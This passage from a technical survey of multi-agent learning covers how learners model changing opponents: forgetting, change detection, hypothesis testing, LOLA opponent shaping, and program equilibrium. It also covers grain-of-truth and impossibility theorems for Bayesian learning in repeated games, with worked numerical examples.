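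Smyrnakis's Kalman-filter method also tracks how uncertain the learner is, and revises its estimates more when it is less certain. This requires storing a table of variances and covariances, with $m^2$ entries for an opponent with $m$ actions. Smyrnakis proves convergence to a pure equilibrium in two-by-two games that have one. Two such learners can miscoordinate by switching at the same moment, so for the proof Smyrnakis adds a small random number to the filter's noise setting to break the symmetry.

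Forgetting reduces only tracking error. In the two-by-two game from Fudenberg and Kreps, the opponent had settled on column 1, so every value of $z$ leads to the same belief and the same mistake about row 1. A short memory can also make a learner easier to manipulate, since an opponent needs fewer rounds to change the learner's belief.

### Detecting a change

Fading works well when the opponent changes gradually. If she changes abruptly, it is better to detect the change and reset. Smyrnakis and Leslie cite a result by Salgado and others that resetting is the best thing to do once a jump is detected.

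A learner detects large jumps faster than small ones. Suppose it knows the probability of heads before and after the jump, and resets when the data favour the new probability over the old by 1,000 to 1. It then needs about 8 rounds on average to detect a jump from 0.2 to 0.8, but about 340 for a jump from 0.5 to 0.6. A fictitious player who had watched the opponent for 1,000 rounds before the larger jump would need another 1,000 just to raise its estimate to 0.5.

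A false alarm hurts performance because the reset leaves the learner with little data. Like forgetting, detection does not reduce influence error, because the learner finds out that the opponent has changed but not why.

### Opponents with a short memory

The learner can predict reactions by assuming that the opponent remembers only the last $L$ stages and adding those stages to the state. The learner in the earlier prisoner's dilemma found the right reply to tit-for-tat this way. This method removes influence error if the opponent's memory is that short and the learner has enough data.

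The amount of data needed grows quickly with the memory length $L$. In a game with ten states and two actions per player, each remembered stage has 40 possible combinations of state and joint action. Including the current state, the learner has to estimate the opponent's action probabilities in 400 situations for $L=1$, 16,000 for $L=2$ and 640,000 for $L=3$. For $L=3$, it would take at least 64 million stages to visit each situation a hundred times, which is enough to keep the typical error to at most 0.05.

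Many learning opponents also remember too much for this method. If an opponent uses geometric fictitious play with $z=0.1$, actions more than 44 rounds old make up only 1% of her belief. But even with just two actions to choose from, the learner's last 44 actions could form about 18 trillion sequences. In that case her belief is a single number, so a learner that knew her rule could predict her by tracking that number instead of the sequences.

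### Testing hypotheses

A learner can also use a simple model and replace it when it fails. Foster and Young proposed this in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003). Each player adopts a hypothesis about the other, plays a nearly best reply to it, and replaces the hypothesis if it fails a statistical test. The players are then close to an equilibrium of the repeated game nearly all the time, without knowing anything about each other's payoffs beforehand.

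Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, give a version with explicit tests for games with one state. Each player holds a belief $b$ and plays a smoothed best reply to it for an epoch of $T$ rounds. At the end of the epoch, with some fixed probability, it runs a test:

1. It compares $b$ with the frequencies of the other players' actions.
2. If they differ by more than a tolerance plus an allowance for noise, it draws a new belief at random.
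3. If they agree, it usually keeps $b$, but it still draws a new belief with probability $\xi^{f(U)}$. Here $U$ is the payoff it expects, $f$ is an increasing function and $\xi$ is a small positive number.

To keep the chance of either kind of error below $\alpha$, an epoch needs

$$T\ge\frac{2m}{\delta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}$$

rounds, where $m$ is the number of joint actions of the other players and $\delta$ is how far beyond the tolerance a wrong belief lies. With $m=2$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, that is about 2,100 rounds. With $\delta=0.01$ it is about 210,000.

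As $\xi$ tends to zero, the players spend almost all their time near equilibria that make the worst-off player's $f(U)$ as large as possible. Suppose $\xi=0.01$, $f(U)=U$, and one equilibrium gives the players payoffs of 3 and 1 while another gives both players 2. In the first, the player with a payoff of 1 abandons a sound belief in 1% of its tests. In the second, each player does so in only 0.01% of its tests, so the second equilibrium lasts much longer.

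*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) extends this to discounted stochastic games, with a separate belief for each state. Random search then accounts for most of the computation. If the opponent has two actions in each of ten states and the learner considers probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are $11^{10}$ possible beliefs, or about 26 billion.

Wang and Wu also apply the method to repeated games by treating the last $L$ public signals as the state. A stationary hypothesis can then include punishments, such as "produce more if the price was low last time", so the learner accounts for them. In their model of firms choosing how much to produce, every outcome that persists earns each firm more than the one-shot equilibrium, provided that the firms are patient, remember enough and monitor each other accurately, and that the learning parameters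 are suitable. Identical firms can come arbitrarily close to monopoly profits. Baek and colleagues' pricing firms reached high prices because their models left out the rival. Wang and Wu's firms do so with nearly correct models of each other, though they still ignore how their own behaviour leads a rival to reject its beliefs.

Players can also test without a model of the opponent. In *Regret testing*, Foster and Young (2006) describe players who respond only to their own payoffs and still come close to Nash equilibrium play in any finite two-player game.

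### Predicting the opponent's update

LOLA stands for learning with opponent-learning awareness. Foerster and others introduced it in 2018 for learners that adjust their strategies by gradients, in the direction that raises their payoff. Let $\theta$ be the learner's strategy parameter and $\phi$ the opponent's. If she takes an ordinary gradient step of size $\eta$, she moves to $\phi+\eta\,\partial J^2/\partial\phi$. The learner asks how its own $\theta$ affects its payoff after that step. To first order in $\eta$, the derivative is

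$$\frac{\partial J^1}{\partial\theta}+\eta\,\frac{\partial^2J^1}{\partial\theta\,\partial\phi}\,\frac{\partial J^2}{\partial\phi}+\eta\,\frac{\partial^2J^2}{\partial\theta\,\partial\phi}\,\frac{\partial J^1}{\partial\phi}.$$

An independent learner uses only the first term. LOLA drops the middle term, which corrects for the opponent's next step, and adds the last term, which multiplies the learner's effect on that step by the step's effect on the learner's payoff. The stationary model leaves out this influence.

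In the game from Fudenberg and Kreps, let $\theta$ be the learner's probability of row 1 and $\phi$ the opponent's probability of column 2. Then

$$J^1=2+2\phi-\theta,\qquad J^2=1-\theta-\phi+3\theta\phi.$$

The ordinary gradient is $-1$, so an independent learner moves towards row 2. The extra term is $\eta\times3\times2=6\eta$, so LOLA moves towards row 1 if $\eta$ is above 1/6. With $\eta=0.05$ the total is $-0.7$, and LOLA makes the same mistake as the independent learner because it counts the effect of only one update. If it counted the effect of four updates, the extra term would be four times as large and the total would be 0.2.

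This method needs the opponent's payoffs, her step size and the form of her update. Later work relaxes these requirements. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into methods that differentiate through the opponent's update, as LOLA does, and methods that treat many of her updates as one long reinforcement-learning problem. The second kind does not need her update rule, but it requires one player to learn slowly while the other updates often. Piche and others (2025) adapt the first kind to large language models, and Segura and others (2025) adapt the second.

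### When both players try to shape each other

If both players use LOLA, each wrongly expects the other to take an ordinary gradient step, but the result can still be good. In matching pennies, let $x$ and $y$ be the amounts by which the players' probabilities of heads exceed one half. Ordinary gradient steps change $x$ in proportion to $4y$ and $y$ in proportion to $-4x$, so the players circle the equilibrium. With step size $\eta=0.05$, their distance from it grows by about 2% per update. LOLA adds $-16\eta x$ and $-16\eta y$ to the respective gradients, which pulls both players towards the equilibrium, and the distance shrinks by about 2% per update instead.

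In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who shape each other's learning can end up cooperating. Weis and colleagues report an explanation from a 2025 paper by Meulemans and others on learning-aware policy gradients, a method that plans over many of the other player's updates. The best strategy against a naive learner is extortion, which means getting it to cooperate while cooperating less oneself. When two extortionists meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Training against a mix of naive and learning-aware players therefore leads a player first away from constant defection and then towards mutual cooperation.

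Weis and colleagues found the same effect without giving their agents any model of how others learn. Their agents are small neural networks with memory that play 100 rounds per episode. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 per round and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector earns 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. Each agent plays half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed player with random probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent is not told which kind of opponent it faces and has to work that out during the episode.

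Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other, but they learned to defect if they trained without the fixed players or were given the opponent's identity, probably because they then had no need to infer the opponent's strategy from its play. The ability to adapt within an episode also made agents vulnerable. When Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt and trained a new one against it, the new agent earned about 1.25 with one training method and about 0.9 with the other. When two such exploiters trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation, though with the first method some pairs later returned to defection.

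This evidence comes from a single game with one state, and training took a lot of data. The agents that used the second method, which builds a predictive model of play, trained on about 800,000 episodes, or 80 million rounds. The agents respond to what the other player does within an episode, but the stationarity assumption remains between episodes, when they adjust their networks by ordinary independent learning, as if the other network were fixed.

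### Policies that read other policies

A learner that can read its opponent's strategy does not need to infer it from behaviour. In a program equilibrium, which Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. A program that cooperates only with programs that behave the same way can sustain cooperation even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But no general procedure can decide how an arbitrary program will behave.

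Lin and colleagues use a large language model as an approximate reader of the opponent's code. The model writes a reply to the code, then revises that reply using the payoffs and the results of software tests. This worked in several small coordination games and in a cooperative foraging game on a grid. The method removes the error of guessing the opponent's strategy from her play, but it requires many calls to a language model and full access to her code. Each revision still treats that code as fixed, although the code may react to the learner's program.

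### Can a model be fully correct?

Each of these methods still assumes something about the opponent that a different learner could violate. One response is to consider a set of strategies so large that it must include the opponent's true strategy.

In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer showed that players who reply optimally to their beliefs learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other actually uses. Their play then comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

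The prediction part follows from Bayes' rule. If the learner initially assigns probability $w$ to the opponent's true strategy, it always assigns the observed actions at least $w$ times their probability under that strategy. If the opponent never randomises, their probability under that strategy is 1, so the learner's probability for the whole record never falls below $w$. Each time the learner assigns a probability of one half or less to the action the opponent takes next, its probability for the record falls by at least half. With $w$ equal to one in a million, this can happen at most 19 times, however long the game lasts. But beliefs about actions nobody takes can stay wrong, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

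The learner's best reply must be among the strategies the opponent considers, and the opponent's best reply must be among those the learner considers. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one set that meets this condition contains strategies that cooperate until a given round, or until someone defects, and defect from then on. A player who expects the other to defect from round 20 may choose to defect from round 19, and that strategy is also in the set. But both players must already agree to consider only strategies of this form.

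Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that less restrictive sets run into trouble. His condition, called neutrality, requires among other things that:

- the set does not depend on the payoffs;
- it treats players and actions symmetrically;
- if it contains a strategy, it also contains trivial variants, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped;
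- for every strategy that randomises, it contains a deterministic one that always picks an action the first might have picked.

In many games, including matching pennies, there is no neutral set of strategies in which players can both learn to predict every strategy and find a best reply.

If the player who wants to match uses a deterministic strategy $s$, then by neutrality the opponent's set contains a strategy that shows the opposite side every time, and $s$ loses every round against it. If the learner could learn to predict this opponent, it would foresee the losses and play differently, so $s$ cannot be its best reply. Randomising does not help, because if a random strategy is a best reply, so is every deterministic strategy consistent with it.

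Nachbar (1996) gives an example in a working version of the paper. Each player thinks the other always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses a fair coin. If both show heads in the first round, the player who wants to match may then show heads forever while the other shows tails forever. After seeing one head and one tail, the matching player is certain that the other is tossing a coin, so every action seems equally good and it can keep losing every round without changing its belief.

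*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalises the theorem, but the result does not rule out learning in every game. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) shows that players only need to be able to predict optimal play, not every strategy in the set. They can do this in a class of games that includes coordination games.

### Players who can never be predicted

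Foster and Young reach a stronger conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), without restricting the players' beliefs or learning rules. They add small random amounts to the payoffs of a game such as matching pennies. The amounts are drawn once from a continuous distribution, and each player knows only their own.

Suppose two players care only about the current round, and player 1 earns 1.03 for matching on heads, 0.98 for matching on tails and −1 otherwise. Player 1 is willing to randomise only if it believes that player 2 will show heads with probability exactly 198/401. Only finitely many records of play are possible by any given round, so its learning rule can produce only finitely many beliefs by then. If the payoffs are drawn at random, the probability that any of these beliefs makes the player indifferent is zero. Both players therefore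 choose heads or tails with certainty. If both also predicted well, each would know the other's choice, and one of them would want to change. So in every round, at least one player's prediction must be badly wrong.

Foster and Young's full proof also covers patient players. It shows that, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not approach a Nash equilibrium. The argument depends on players optimising exactly. The hypothesis-testing players in their 2003 paper avoid the problem because they only have to choose nearly best replies, and such a reply can be random even when the player is not exactly indifferent between the actions.

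### A set that contains its own best replies

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein answered both impossibility results in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). If two programs predict each other by running each other's code, neither ever finishes. Their solution gives both programs a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program also consults the oracle. A program could query the oracle about which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produce the other. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, which makes both outputs equally likely.

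The set of strategies that can use such an oracle contains every computable strategy, as well as best replies to beliefs that spread probability over the whole set. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, explain why this does not contradict the earlier theorems. The set violates neutrality because some of its random strategies have no deterministic counterpart in it. Foster and Young's argument fails here because the set is countable and excludes payoffs changed by arbitrary real amounts. The oracle can also make two actions exactly equal in value, so a rational player can randomise between them.

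Wyeth and colleagues also correct the 2016 paper, which had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They prove that when Bayesian players know the repeated game they are in, their play comes to approximate a Nash equilibrium. A Bayesian player who does not know the game may explore too little and keep playing badly, so they use Thompson sampling for that case. Each player draws a possible environment according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for it for a while, and then draws again. The probability that each player's strategy is close to a best reply then tends to one, even in a game that never repeats.

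The 2016 paper calls its solution "purely theoretical", and no computer can run these players exactly. Their strategies are limit-computable, which means a program can produce better and better approximations but can never determine how close it is. The players must also share the same oracle, which settles in advance how their beliefs about each other fit together. Nachbar's neutrality condition seems to be meant to exclude this kind of prior coordination.

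### Why some wrong models cost less than others

Some misspecification is therefore hard for practical learners to avoid. Nachbar concludes that "some degree of naiveté is unavoidable", but still hopes for learners more sophisticated than fictitious players, who miss cycles that are obvious to an outsider.

The impossibility theorems do not say how much a wrong model costs, and the argument from Bayes' rule shows that closeness helps. Suppose no hypothesis is true, but one with initial probability $w$ has an average divergence of $\epsilon$ per round from the opponent's actual strategy. After $k$ rounds, the learner's expected average divergence is at most

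$$\epsilon+\frac{\ln(1/w)}{k}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.001$, $w=10^{-6}$ and $k=100{,}000$, the bound is about 0.0011, so the typical error in the action probabilities is at most 0.024. A set of hypotheses that includes the opponent's main reactions can therefore predict well without containing her exact rule. But the set must contain a hypothesis whose divergence from her rule is small for the play that actually occurs, and a set that leaves out her reactions may not.

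A model can also be wrong about things that do not affect the choice of action. In the game from Fudenberg and Kreps, the opponent counts actions and does not follow gradients. A learner that believed the opponent took gradient steps of 0.05, and looked far enough ahead, would still move towards row 1, which is better for a patient learner. The stationary model, which is also false, leads to the wrong row.
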